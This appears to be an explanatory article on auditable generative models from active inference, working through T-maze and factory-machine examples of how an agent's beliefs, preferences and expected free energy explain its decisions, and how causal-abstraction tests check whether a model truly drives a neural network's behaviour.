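# Auditable generative models for explaining and verifying the decisions of autonomous agents

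## What is an auditable generative model?

An auditable generative model is an explicit probability model of the world that an artificial agent uses to compute its decisions. Its designers define and name every variable, so an inspector can look up what the agent believed, which outcomes it preferred and why one action scored best. The idea comes mainly from active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent updates its beliefs and chooses its actions by minimising free energy, roughly the mismatch between what its model predicts and what it observes. Some proponents of active inference now present it as a way to build explainable AI, because most current AI systems are neural networks whose parameters have no names.

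In one simple simulated decision, an agent stands at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One of the two upper arms holds cheese and the other an electric shock, with equal odds of either arrangement, and an agent that enters either arm cannot leave it. The remaining arm holds only a cue that reveals where the cheese is. The agent goes to the cue first and then to the cheese. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use this simplified version of a maze that has long been a test case in the field.

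An inspector who asks why the agent went to the cue might receive a log, a written explanation, or the model itself. The log lists the move to the cue arm, the observation "right", and the move to the right arm. It can be accurate in every line and still leave out the reason. The explanation is a sentence written afterwards, by the agent or another program, saying that the agent was unsure where the cheese was and went to find out. It is the easiest of the three to read, but it may be false. The model consists of tables of probabilities with even odds on the cheese's location, a strong preference for cheese over shock, and a score for each available move. It contains the reason, provided that the agent really did compute its move from it.

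### The basic terms

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over the hidden states of the world and the observations they produce. A hidden state is a fact that the agent cannot observe directly, such as the side of the maze on which the cheese lies. An observation is whatever reaches the agent's sensors, such as the direction of the cue. With *s* for the hidden state and *o* for the observation, the model is

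P(*o*, *s*) = P(*o* | *s*) P(*s*),

where P(*s*) is how probable each state was beforehand and P(*o* | *s*) is how probable each observation is if that state holds. In the maze there are four combinations of cheese (left or right) and cue (left or right). With a reliable cue, the two matching combinations have probability one half each and the two mismatched ones have probability zero. Once the cue points right, a single combination survives, and the probability that the cheese is on the right goes from one half to one. That number is the agent's belief. The word is technical here: a belief is the probability that an agent assigns to a hidden state given its observations so far, and it carries no commitment about minds or consciousness.

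An agent that acts also needs a world model, the part of the generative model that predicts how the environment changes after each action. For example, it might predict that a step to the right leads into the right arm and that the agent stays there whatever steps it takes next. An active inference agent also has a preference distribution, which encodes how much it wants each outcome as a probability, high for cheese and low for shock. This puts wants and beliefs into the same format, and an inspector can read both. The agent then compares plans, which are sequences of future actions, by their expected free energy, a score that is lower for plans likely to bring preferred outcomes or useful information. Active inference papers call such a sequence a "policy", but elsewhere in AI research a policy is a mapping from situations to actions, so "plan" is less ambiguous.

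"Generative" here has its older statistical sense, meaning that the model describes how hidden causes generate data. It need not produce text or pictures. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) describes an agent that tracks electricity demand on the German grid and adjusts power generation to match, so its output is a control decision. A language model is also a probability model, but of strings of text. Its behaviour comes from training, and nobody defined variables in it to stand for particular things.

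An explanation is faithful when it names what actually produced the decision. "It was unsure where the cheese was" plausibly explains why an agent visited the cue arm, but it would be false if the programmer had hard-coded that first move. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) requires that changing the factors named by a faithful interpretation change the outputs as the interpretation predicts. To tell the two kinds of agent apart in the maze, an experimenter could fix the agent's starting belief at the correct side and see whether it still visits the cue.

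Verification means showing that an agent's behaviour meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions, including in situations that have not yet arisen. An audit usually examines past behaviour. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the end product of an audit as a verdict that a particular action, in its context, complied with or violated a stated rule, together with the component responsible and a guarantee that the supporting record is intact. That record is the audit log, which is kept as the agent runs so that someone can later reconstruct its decisions and actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's inputs, software tool use, outputs and reasoning traces, including rejected plans, and to make the log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected. Any agent can have such a log, with or without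 an explicit model behind it.

### An agent that answers questions about its moves

In *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, the neuroscientists Parr and Pezzulo (2021) proposed using generative models for explanation in the form that later papers take up. They asked how anyone would know that a machine understood why it had acted as it did. Their working answer was that the machine must infer why it acted and be able to communicate that inference when asked. It makes the inference as a scientist would test hypotheses against data, by listing candidate reasons, predicting a course of action from each, and keeping the reason whose prediction best fits what happened. Active inference supplies the kinds of reason. For example, people go to a restaurant because they expect to be fed, read the menu because they do not know what is on offer, and order the usual because they always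 do.

To test this, they simulated an agent in a T-maze and then asked it a question about its moves. The agent's generative model had two levels that ran at different speeds. The faster level represented the agent's location, the side of the reward and the words of a tiny language. The slower level represented what had to persist throughout the exercise: the first and second moves, the reward's location, which move the question was about, and the stage of the task (solve the maze, listen, answer). States at the slower level predict states at the faster one. For example, if the stage is "answer", the question is about the first move and that move went to the cue, the model predicts the phrases "did not know", "explored" and "the cue" in the slots of a sentence template. The agent speaks by producing the word that is most probable given its current beliefs.

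The slower states also bias the agent's choice of plan in the maze. The states from which the agent draws its explanation therefore have some causal influence on its behaviour, which a commentary added afterwards would not have.

In the simulation, the agent began with even odds on the reward's location. It went to the cue, saw that the reward was on the right, and went there. When asked about its first move, it said that it had not known where the reward was and had gone to the cue to explore. When asked about its second, it said that it had known where the reward was and had gone to find it. Parr and Pezzulo could check both answers against the agent's beliefs at each step, and both were correct.

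They then broke the model's assumptions by starting a new run at the question, with no maze beforehand, so the agent had nothing to explain. It had two chances to answer. It first said that it had not known where the reward was but had gone straight to the left arm to find it, which made little sense. Its second answer was a coherent story in which it had guessed the location and been wrong. The agent had received its own words as observations and updated its beliefs to fit them. Parr and Pezzulo conclude that explaining oneself is always confabulation, constrained to varying degrees by data. They also note that their agent had no way to answer "I don't know", and suggest adding one.

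The failed run is the more instructive of the two for an inspector. Before the agent first spoke, its beliefs about what it had done were spread over several possibilities, which an inspector could have seen by reading the probabilities. The agent's sentences hid this uncertainty, and speaking then changed its beliefs. So even with an explicit model, beliefs recorded at the moment of decision are better evidence about the decision than beliefs read after the agent has talked about it, because what the agent said may have changed them.

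In a follow-up, *The active construction of past episodes*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026) use the same structure to study human memory loss. They replace the maze with a walk along a forked path, with one branch flooded and a signpost a little before the fork. They simulate four kinds of damage to the model: to the encoding of the episode, to its retention, to its retrieval into words, and to the suppression of current sights while the walker recalls past ones. The retrieval damage weakens only the link between the remembered episode and the words for it. An agent's record of its conduct and its report of that conduct are thus separate parts of the model, and either can be faulty.

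All of this evidence comes from very small simulations, with a handful of locations and a few sentence frames. They show that an agent can compute an account of its behaviour from the same model that drives the behaviour, but not whether the method would work for an agent with thousands of variables.

### The layered architecture of 2023

*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) applies this line of work to AI systems. It proposes a system with three core levels, adapted from a model of human attention. The lowest level infers the state of the world and selects outward actions. The middle level uses those inferences as data and controls attention, meaning how much weight the system gives to different inputs. The top level uses the middle level's inferences to track where attention currently lies. The paper uses "introspection"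 to mean this process of making inferences about the system's own inferences. A reporting interface, for which the paper suggests a large language model, then translates the system's beliefs and decisions into ordinary language.

They make two claims for the design. The first is that the factors in a generative model carry explicit labels, so their contributions "can be read directly off its structure". The tables in such a model do have fixed roles by convention. **A** links observations to the states that cause them, **B** gives the transitions between states, **C** the preferred outcomes, **D** the starting beliefs and **E** any habitual bias towards particular plans. In the maze example, an inspector would find the even odds in **D** and the preference for cheese in **C**.

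That is a real advantage over a neural network, but the claim conflates reading the agent's assumptions with knowing how much each one contributed to a decision. An auditor can read the assumptions directly but has to calculate their contributions, because a plan's score depends on several tables at once. The designers also choose the labels, and a label is only as accurate as the match between the variable and the thing it names.

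The second, bolder claim is that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", at least "at one level", because it gives direct access to the agent's beliefs and to how it updates them. That qualification matters because the paper expects auditors to be fluent in the workings of such models, and few of the people affected by a decision will be. This is presumably why it proposes a language model as translator. But a language model is itself a black box, as the paper acknowledges, so the last step of an otherwise transparent design is opaque. In every failure that Raval and colleagues observed with such explainers, the explanation was fluent and wrong.

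Albarracin and colleagues report no experiment. They cite the 2021 maze simulation as proof that an active inference agent can report on itself, and they hope that shared world-modelling standards will make this possible in larger systems. The IEEE, an engineering body, was developing those standards at the time, and they disclose that they contribute to the work. All seven authors also list an affiliation with the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops active inference systems, and VERSES supported the paper's open-access publication. They therefore have a stake in the design they argue for, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

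Albarracin and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist most closely associated with active inference, also co-wrote the 2026 maze paper, which restates the case more carefully. Wilson and colleagues describe a chain that runs from updated beliefs, through preferences and expected free energy, to the choice of a plan and then to an action. They call an agent explainable if an observer can trace the action back along this chain. They add that because the agent always chooses by the same rule, odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, so an inspector knows where to look. This assumes that the software carries out the rule correctly. Their simulations measure how much control the agent has over what it will observe next. They did not test whether such a model helps a human inspector find the cause of a bad decision faster or more often.

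### Built in, recovered, or put into words

"The model behind a decision" can refer to three situations, and an inspector has different evidence in each.

The maze agents compute from a model that their designers built in, and the inspector reads the same tables that the agents used. There is therefore little doubt that this is the agents' model, though it may still describe the world inaccurately or have poorly chosen labels.

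A trained system, such as a language model that books travel or writes code, comes with no such document. A researcher may still try to recover a model from the system's behaviour or from the activity inside the network, but the result is a hypothesis about the agent. It can fit every decision so far and fail on the next one, because the agent never used it to compute anything. Yang raises a related objection that tools which interpret a network from outside after training mix their own approximation errors into the interpretation. Yang would rather build systems with readable checkpoints inside the computation, where an auditor can step in before the output appears, and calls this "generative interpretability". The term is unrelated to generative models in the sense used above. Yang's paper argues for a research programme and does not present a working system at the scale of a modern language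 model.

The account may also be in words, written by the agent, as in the 2021 simulation, or by a separate language model that describes the agent's decisions. It may also be a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before it answers. Yang places chain of thought at the boundary of the computation because each word is already an output, and the process that produced it remains opaque.

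A single system can combine these. The 2023 architecture has a built-in model at the bottom and prose written by a language model at the top. An operator who sees only the prose is relying on an account in words, however good the underlying model is.

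## How is a decision read off the model?

If designers built a model into an agent, an inspector can repeat the agent's calculation and find the number that decided the choice. The calculation is small enough to do by hand for an active inference agent controlling a factory machine that may have a hidden fault. An alarm has just sounded, and the agent must either run the machine or stop it. The agent leans towards running the machine, even though it strongly prefers to avoid a breakdown.

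### From the tables to a belief

As van Oostrum, Langer and Ay explain in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), the generative model of an agent that acts in discrete steps is a product of small tables. For one observation, one action and one outcome, it is

P(*s*₁) × P(*o*₁ | *s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *a*) × P(*o*₂ | *s*₂).

Here *s*₁ is the state of the machine at the start, *o*₁ is the alarm or its silence, *a* is the action, *s*₂ is the state that follows and *o*₂ is the outcome. The machine's tables, with their usual letters, are these:

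- The prior, **D**: the machine is faulty with probability 0.1 and sound with probability 0.9.
- The likelihood, **A**: the alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. A running machine yields product if it is sound and breaks down if it is faulty. A stopped machine idles in either case.
- The transitions, **B**: the action determines whether the machine is running or stopped, and leaves any fault as it was.
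- The preferences, **C**: 0.85 for product, 0.14 for idling and 0.01 for breakdown.

The agent has no habits, so table **E** plays no part.

When the alarm sounds, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability of an alarm in that state. This gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a faulty machine and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a fault-free one. Dividing 0.08 by the total, 0.17, gives the agent's updated belief in a fault, 0.47. This is below one half, even though the alarm catches four faults in five, because most machines are fault-free. Out of 1,000 machines, 80 of the 100 faulty ones set off the alarm, but so do 90 of the 900 fault-free ones.

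In a longer task, the agent repeats this at every step. It uses the transition table to predict the current state from its last belief, then multiplies that prediction by the likelihood of the new observation.

### Scoring the two plans

The agent next predicts what each plan would bring. Running the machine yields product with probability 0.53 and a breakdown with probability 0.47. Stopping it yields idling for certain. The agent then gives each plan a score, its expected free energy *G*:

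*G* = −(expected log preference + expected information gain).

In symbols, with *C*(*o*) for the preference distribution and Q for the agent's predictions under plan *π*,

*G*(*π*) = −( E[ln *C*(*o*)] + E[D( Q(*s* | *o*, *π*) ‖ Q(*s* | *π*) )] ),

where E is an average over the outcomes that the agent predicts. A lower score is better.

The expected log preference measures how desirable an action's possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. The natural logarithms of the three preferences are −0.16 for product, −1.97 for idling and −4.61 for breakdown. The expected log preference is 0.53 × (−0.16) + 0.47 × (−4.61) = −2.25 for running and −1.97 for stopping. On preferences alone, stopping is better by 0.29.

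The expected information gain measures how far the outcome would shift the agent's beliefs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. D(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all states. If the agent runs the machine and gets product, the machine must be sound, so the agent's belief in that state rises from 0.53 to 1, a divergence of ln(1/0.53) = 0.64. If the machine breaks down, the belief in a fault rises from 0.47 to 1, a divergence of 0.75. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.69 nats. This is almost exactly one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A stopped machine idles whether or not it is faulty, so stopping brings no information.

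*G* is therefore 2.25 − 0.69 = 1.56 for running and 1.97 for stopping.

The agent turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(run) = e^(−*γG*(run)) / (e^(−*γG*(run)) + e^(−*γG*(stop))).

The number *γ*, called the precision, sets how strictly the agent follows the scores. With *γ* = 1 it runs the machine with probability 0.60, and with *γ* = 4 it would do so with probability 0.83. The scores explain why the agent leans towards running the machine, but with *γ* = 1 it still stops four times in ten when faced with the same alarm. Explaining why it ran the machine on this occasion therefore also requires a record of the random draw. Some active inference agents avoid the random draw by always taking the plan with the lowest *G*.

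An inspector can now say that information seeking decided the choice. The preference term contributes 0.29 towards stopping and the information term contributes 0.69 towards running, so running has a total advantage of 0.40.

Van Oostrum and colleagues show that *G* also exactly equals the sum of two other terms, risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the agent knew the state. In the machine example, the state and the action determine the outcome, so ambiguity is zero for both plans and all of *G* is risk. On this reading, curiosity plays no part in the decision. The agent prefers outcomes in the proportions 85, 14 and 1, and a mixture of product and breakdowns diverges less from those proportions than the certainty of idling does. Both readings are algebraically correct, but they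 suggest quite different explanations of the decision.

### How this differs from maximising expected utility

An agent that maximises expected utility assigns a number to each outcome and chooses the plan with the highest average. If its utilities are the log preferences above, it stops the machine. It values information only when that information could change a later choice. In the machine example there is no later choice, so the diagnosis is worth nothing to it, whereas the active inference agent values the diagnosis in full.

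The expected-utility maximiser favours stopping the machine once it puts the probability of a fault above 0.41, while the active inference agent favours stopping only above about 0.56. Between those two values, the active inference agent favours running the machine, even though it would favour stopping if it acted on its preferences alone.

Wilson and colleagues rely on the same property in their maze. They let the agent plan only one step ahead, so it cannot foresee using the cue to find the cheese. It still goes to the cue because it values the one bit of information the cue provides. That is harmless in a maze where looking carries no penalty, but in the factory the agent gets nearly as much information by risking the machine. Wilson and colleagues suggest changing the formalism so that agents seek information only about the kinds of observation they have preferences over. This would not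 help in the factory, because the agent has preferences about breakdowns.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, argue that the active inference rule is safer. They describe a maze in which one arm pays 1,000 dollars per step, the other costs 1,000 dollars per step, and a cue shows which is which. The agent has two moves. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent about its first move, because the average reward is zero at every location. Adding a bonus for information gets the agent out of the starting position but leaves it indifferent between the cue and the arms. By their account, the active inference agent goes to the cue first, then collects the money on its second move without ever risking the loss. They attribute this to the risk aversion that comes with expected free energy. In their version, the preferences attach to hidden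 states, and the formula used above gives only a lower bound on the score.

Such an agent's aversion to risk depends on how its designers turn dollars into preferences. If log preference rises in proportion to dollars, an even gamble between winning and losing 1,000 has the same expected log preference as a certain zero. In the maze of van Oostrum and colleagues, reward, no reward and loss have weights of 3, 2 and 1, whose logarithms are 1.10, 0.69 and 0. An even gamble between reward and loss therefore averages 0.55, which is worse than the 0.69 for a certain no reward.

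Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a reward maximiser would behave just like their agent if its designer charged one dollar for staying in the middle and raised the loss to 1,001 dollars. They object that nobody can say whether the right figure is 1,001 or 1,005, and that the choice could matter in complex environments. This is a fair objection to tuning rewards, but it also applies to preference distributions. In the factory, lowering the preference for breakdown from 0.01 to 0.001 reverses the agent's decision, and few designers could say which number they meant.

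Researchers also disagree about whether agents must use *G* at all. Da Costa and colleagues derive it from assumptions about the physics of large-scale agents, including that the agent responds deterministically to its environment. Van Oostrum and colleagues leave its justification to others. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats the whole problem with standard approximation methods, without expected free energy. This dispute matters less to an inspector than which formula a particular agent computes.

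The scoring formula can easily become unclear, as it does in *BRAIN* (Basaran, Maier and Dressler, 2026). The agent in that paper divides a mobile network cell's radio capacity among three kinds of traffic with different needs, such as high speed or short delay. It scores each action, takes the one with the lowest score, and logs its beliefs, every action's score and the choice. The score has two terms, divergence from preferred outcomes and information gain, and plots show information gain dominating early in the run and preferences later. The paper's pseudocode subtracts the information gain from the divergence. Applied to the factory machine, that formula counts the information twice and gives running a score of 0.87. Another equation in the paper adds the information gain, though the text beside it describes information as lowering the score. With that sign, running scores 2.94 and the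 agent would stop the machine. Da Costa and colleagues' claim that all differences in behaviour between active inference agents are explicit in their world models therefore holds only among agents that use the same scoring formula.

### Why this and not that

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind. "Why did it run the machine?" means "Why did it run the machine rather than stop it?" *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) builds on this observation, which it takes from research on how people explain things to each other. An answer to such a question, called a contrastive explanation, only needs to give the difference between the two cases.

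Their own agent uses written rules and penalties instead of the factory agent's probabilities. It draws up a monthly schedule for hospital nurses, and each rule a schedule breaks adds penalty points, such as three for ignoring a nurse's preferred day off. When a user asks why Zelda has Saturday 3 February off, the program forbids that day off, solves the whole problem again and checks for new penalties. It finds one and reports that any other schedule would break the rule that Zelda's first day off should be a Saturday.

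The same method works on a probability model, where it also shows how much each factor contributes. The agent runs the machine rather than stopping it because running is better by 0.69 on information and worse by only 0.29 on preferences. An inspector can find out what would have changed the decision with a counterfactual query, which means altering one entry in the model and recalculating. *G* for stopping is 1.97 in every case below, because stopping always leads to idling and the preference for idling stays at 0.14.

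| Change | Belief in a fault | *G* for running | Probability of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.56 | 0.60 |
| The alarm stays silent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| The agent ignores information gain | 0.47 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Preferences of 0.859, 0.14 and 0.001 | 0.47 | 2.64 | 0.34 |
| Faults are twice as common (0.2) | 0.67 | 2.49 | 0.37 |
| False alarms are rarer (0.01) | 0.90 | 3.83 | 0.13 |

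The second row shows that the agent did not ignore the alarm. The alarm cut the probability of running from 0.86 to 0.60, but this was not enough to make the agent favour stopping. The fourth row shows how sensitive the decision is to the smallest number in the preference table. With the preference for idling held at 0.14, the decision changes when the preference for breakdown falls to about 0.004.

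The third row removes the information term, which replaces the agent's decision rule with expected-utility maximisation. The other rows change a table or an observation and keep the rule. The third row's result also depends on splitting *G* into preference and information. If *G* were split into risk and ambiguity instead, removing the ambiguity term would change nothing, because that term is zero. Changes to the tables give the same answers under either split, so they are the safer basis for an explanation.

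An inspector can test the curiosity reading without changing the formula by offering the agent a new option. Suppose the agent could stop the machine and have a technician examine it, and had no preference about what the technician finds. Under this plan the machine idles, which has a log preference of −1.97, and the agent gains the full 0.69 nats of information, so *G* is 1.27, which beats both original plans. The agent would therefore choose a safe way to find out about the fault over running the machine. That supports the first reading and suggests a repair that doesn't change the agent's preferences.

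Each of these queries covers one situation. Showing that the agent will keep breakdowns below some rate in all situations requires a proof. Whether these numbers produced the action is a separate question.

### Where a surprising act comes from

Suppose the machine breaks down and its owner thinks the agent should have stopped it. Wilson and colleagues list three sources of odd behaviour (beliefs, preferences and model assumptions), and each calls for a different repair in the factory.

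The belief may have been wrong. If maintenance records show that two machines in ten are faulty, the prior should have been 0.2 and the agent would have favoured stopping. The preferences may also have been wrong. The designer gave a breakdown 0.01, but if the owner regards one as a disaster, 0.001 would have been closer to the truth. Or the model may have misrepresented the alarm. If sound machines set it off only once in a hundred times, the alarm was much stronger evidence than the agent assumed. Any one of these corrections would make the agent favour stopping. The calculation shows which entries could have changed the outcome, but not which of them is mistaken. To find that out, the inspector has to go outside the model and check the maintenance records, test the alarm or talk to the owner.

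There may also be no mistake. Even if the model is correct, 47 in 100 machines whose alarm sounds are faulty, so an agent that runs some of them will sometimes break one. An owner who finds that unacceptable is objecting to the preferences or the scoring rule.

A habit table or, in some designs, an extra term in *G* can also alter a choice, and an inspector who compared only the preferences and the information gain would miss either influence. The habit table multiplies each plan's probability by how customary the plan is. In the factory, a habit that favoured stopping by three to two would almost exactly cancel the agent's lean. The agent in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) has an extra term that steers it towards preferred states, as opposed to preferred observations.

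The tables may also change as the agent learns. Van Oostrum and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the agent keeps a count for each table entry and uses the proportions as probabilities. A prior of 0.1 might come from counts of one faulty machine and nine sound ones. After a breakdown the agent is certain that the machine was faulty, so it adds one to the faulty count and the prior becomes 2/11, or 0.18. If it learns nothing else, its belief that the machine is faulty will be 0.64 after the next alarm, and the probability of running will be 0.40. The same alarm now makes the agent favour the opposite action, so an inspector needs the tables as they stood at the time of the decision.

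Good prediction, the agent's own measure of success, is weak evidence that its model suits its task. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) trained simulated agents to drive around a racetrack without touching the walls. Agents that learned all their tables at once generally settled into repeating a single turn, with internal states unrelated to what they observed. The researchers then made the task easier by estimating the link between states and observations from samples. Even so, how well an agent predicted its next observation was almost uncorrelated with how well it avoided the walls (correlations between 0.02 and −0.11). A few agents predicted extremely well but spent nearly all their time stuck, presumably because an agent against a wall observes much the same thing at every step.

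### Many states and long plans

The machine example has one hidden fault and two plans, but the numbers of possible states and plans grow exponentially in larger problems. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a factory make about a million possible states, and a complete transition table needs about a trillion entries for each action. An agent with four actions has 16 two-step plans and over a million ten-step plans. If each fact depends on only a few others, designers can use smaller tables. But *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy, describes calculating *G* for every plan and notes that the exact belief update is commonly intractable.

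Agents therefore approximate, and the approximations affect the explanation. This happens even in the T-maze of van Oostrum and colleagues, which has only 16 plans. The most probable first move is correctly to the cue, but the most probable complete plan is to visit the cue twice (0.091), ahead of visiting the cue and then an arm (0.083). The second visit would teach the agent nothing. The plan scores well because a common shortcut adds up *G* step by step without accounting for what the agent will have learned on the way, and so counts the same information twice. This does no harm to the agent's behavior, because the agent executes only the first action of a plan and then plans again. But an inspector who took the top-scoring plan as the agent's intention would describe a plan that the agent never carries out.

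The published probabilities also don't match the transitions stated in the paper. Under those transitions, an agent that enters an arm stays there, so all four plans that begin with the right arm lead to the same place and should be equally probable. The table gives them probabilities from 0.041 to 0.083, so the simulation behind it seems to have used different transitions. An explicit model lets readers catch this kind of error, but the model described in a paper may not be the one used in the simulation.

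Da Costa and colleagues list several methods for scaling up to larger agents, each of which makes decisions harder to inspect. Layered models can use deep neural networks for some of their parts, and those parts have no labels. A network can learn to produce beliefs directly from observations, which is fast but skips the calculation that an inspector would retrace. Tree search examines only the more promising plans, so the reason an agent didn't choose a plan may be that it never scored it.

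Contrastive queries run into the same limit because each one poses a new planning problem. When a user asked Merhout and Inclezan's program why Howard, a nurse with no stated preferences, did not have the day shift on 8 February, the solver could not work through all the possible schedules. The program stops searching if five seconds pass without a new solution, then uses the best schedule found so far. It reported that "all possible schedules" would break rules, such as the one giving Yanni her preferred shift, and added that other schedules might break different ones. An interrupted search cannot support a claim about all schedules, and although the schedule it found had a penalty, one without a penalty may have existed. Of the 12 people who judged the explanation, none said that it failed to make sense, though five wanted more information.

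## When does a model explain a decision?

The factory agent's calculation explains why it leans towards running the machine only if the agent actually performed that calculation. Before relying on a model as the explanation of a decision, an inspector has to establish five things:

- The agent computed its decision from the model.
- Each variable tracks the thing that its label names.
- No other model fits the evidence equally well, or the inspector knows which others do.
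- A person can follow the model.
- The model matches the agent closely enough in the situation where it made the decision.

Any of these five can fail while the others hold. If an agent has a built-in model, reading its software provides much of the evidence that the agent used the model. If somebody recovered the model from a trained network, all five are open questions.

### The agent computed its decision from the model

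Suppose a vendor sells the factory agent with its probability tables on display, but an older controller makes the choices. The controller runs the machine 60% of the time after an alarm and 86% of the time after silence, as the tables imply. The log fits the model, the labels are right and anybody can check the arithmetic. But when the owner lowers the preference for a breakdown from 0.01 to 0.001, which should make the agent stop more often, the controller keeps running the machine at the same rates because it doesn't use the tables.

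An inspector can also catch this by changing the agent's belief and watching its choice, as in the maze. Just after an alarm, the inspector changes the agent's belief in a fault from 0.47 to 0.02, the belief it would hold after silence. An agent that computes its choice from that belief will run the machine 86 times in 100, even though the alarm is sounding. The old controller will still run it 60 times in 100.

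Causal abstraction extends this test to systems whose parts have no names. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) points out that engineers already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, since they can list its weights and activations. But this list gives a human reader no understanding. The theory defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of those details rather than a "just-so" story about them.

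It compares two causal models, the real system *L* and the simple model *H*. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others, and an intervention overrides a rule and fixes its variable at a chosen value. One map, τ, translates states of the system into values of the simple model's variables. Another, ω, translates interventions on the system into interventions on the simple model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require in essence that

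τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers, where Run gives the values that all the variables take after the intervention. An experimenter can intervene on the system, let it run and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same values.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, holds the partial sum in a particular group of neurons, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The experimenter then runs it on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activity of those neurons and pastes it into the first run. If the neurons hold the partial sum, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the simple model does after the same swap.

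A single swap is weak evidence. If those neurons held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the network would also output 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Copying from a run on 4, 5 and 9 would distinguish the two hypotheses, since the original predicts 12 and the alternative predicts 15. The formal test therefore requires agreement for every pair of inputs.

The same researchers applied the method to two networks that judged the logical relation between sentences containing words such as "every", "some" and "not". One network scored 88% on a hard test and partly matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm, while the other scored 46% and showed no match. Swapping provides stronger evidence than training a classifier to read a fact from a network's activity, because the classifier may pick up information that the network never uses.

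Exact agreement is rare in practice, so researchers report the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect. They also have to find the variable, which a network usually spreads over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that rotates the coordinates used to describe the neurons' activity, so that a variable can be a direction across many neurons. The method learns the rotation that makes the swaps best match the predicted effects, and in one experiment it reached 100% agreement.

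The test faces a serious objection when the map is learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that some activity in each layer can produce each output, and that the algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order. Because the input can be identified from any layer, a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variable itself and then set the layer's activity to produce the required answer.

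They showed that this happens in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a flexible map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of swaps, even though such models can't do the task. Under linear maps, which can only rotate the space, agreement rose during training roughly in step with the model's real ability. The researchers were therefore inclined to trust linear maps, but said they could not formally justify the preference.

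Geiger and colleagues reply by separating implementation from explanation. They accept the theorem and agree that a system implements any algorithm it matches under some map, in the minimal sense that someone with the map could control the system through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that an explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. Sutter's results support this, because the flexible map failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

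This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means the swap test gives the inspector weaker evidence than it seemed to. Passing the test shows that someone could steer the system through a variable, but not that the system ordinarily works that way, even if the map must be linear.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Parasite Features* with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The model might plausibly have a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the "carry" in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found two dimensions of the model's activity where such swaps worked well. But when they deleted those two dimensions, the model still added with 98.8% accuracy, so its addition barely depended on them.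 The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without, and one that pushes the answer up or down by ten. The researchers caution that the deletion result is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can compensate for deleted parts.

Researchers also found a map for a variable that no competent model of English should use, one that makes the verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender ("the man is", "the woman are"). An inspector should therefore choose the type of map before the test, score it on unfamiliar inputs, and delete the variable as well as swapping it. Repeating the test on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control. If the copy scores equally well, the score reflects the power of the map.

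### Each label names what its variable tracks

Now suppose the factory agent does compute its choices from its belief that the machine is "faulty", but the alarm that drives this belief is actually a temperature sensor. In a hot room, the agent stops a sound machine. The explanation "it believed that the machine was faulty" describes the calculation accurately but misleads the owner, who will look for a fault when the problem is the heating. This differs from an ordinary false alarm, where a variable that tracks faults is occasionally wrong, because this variable reliably tracks temperature instead.

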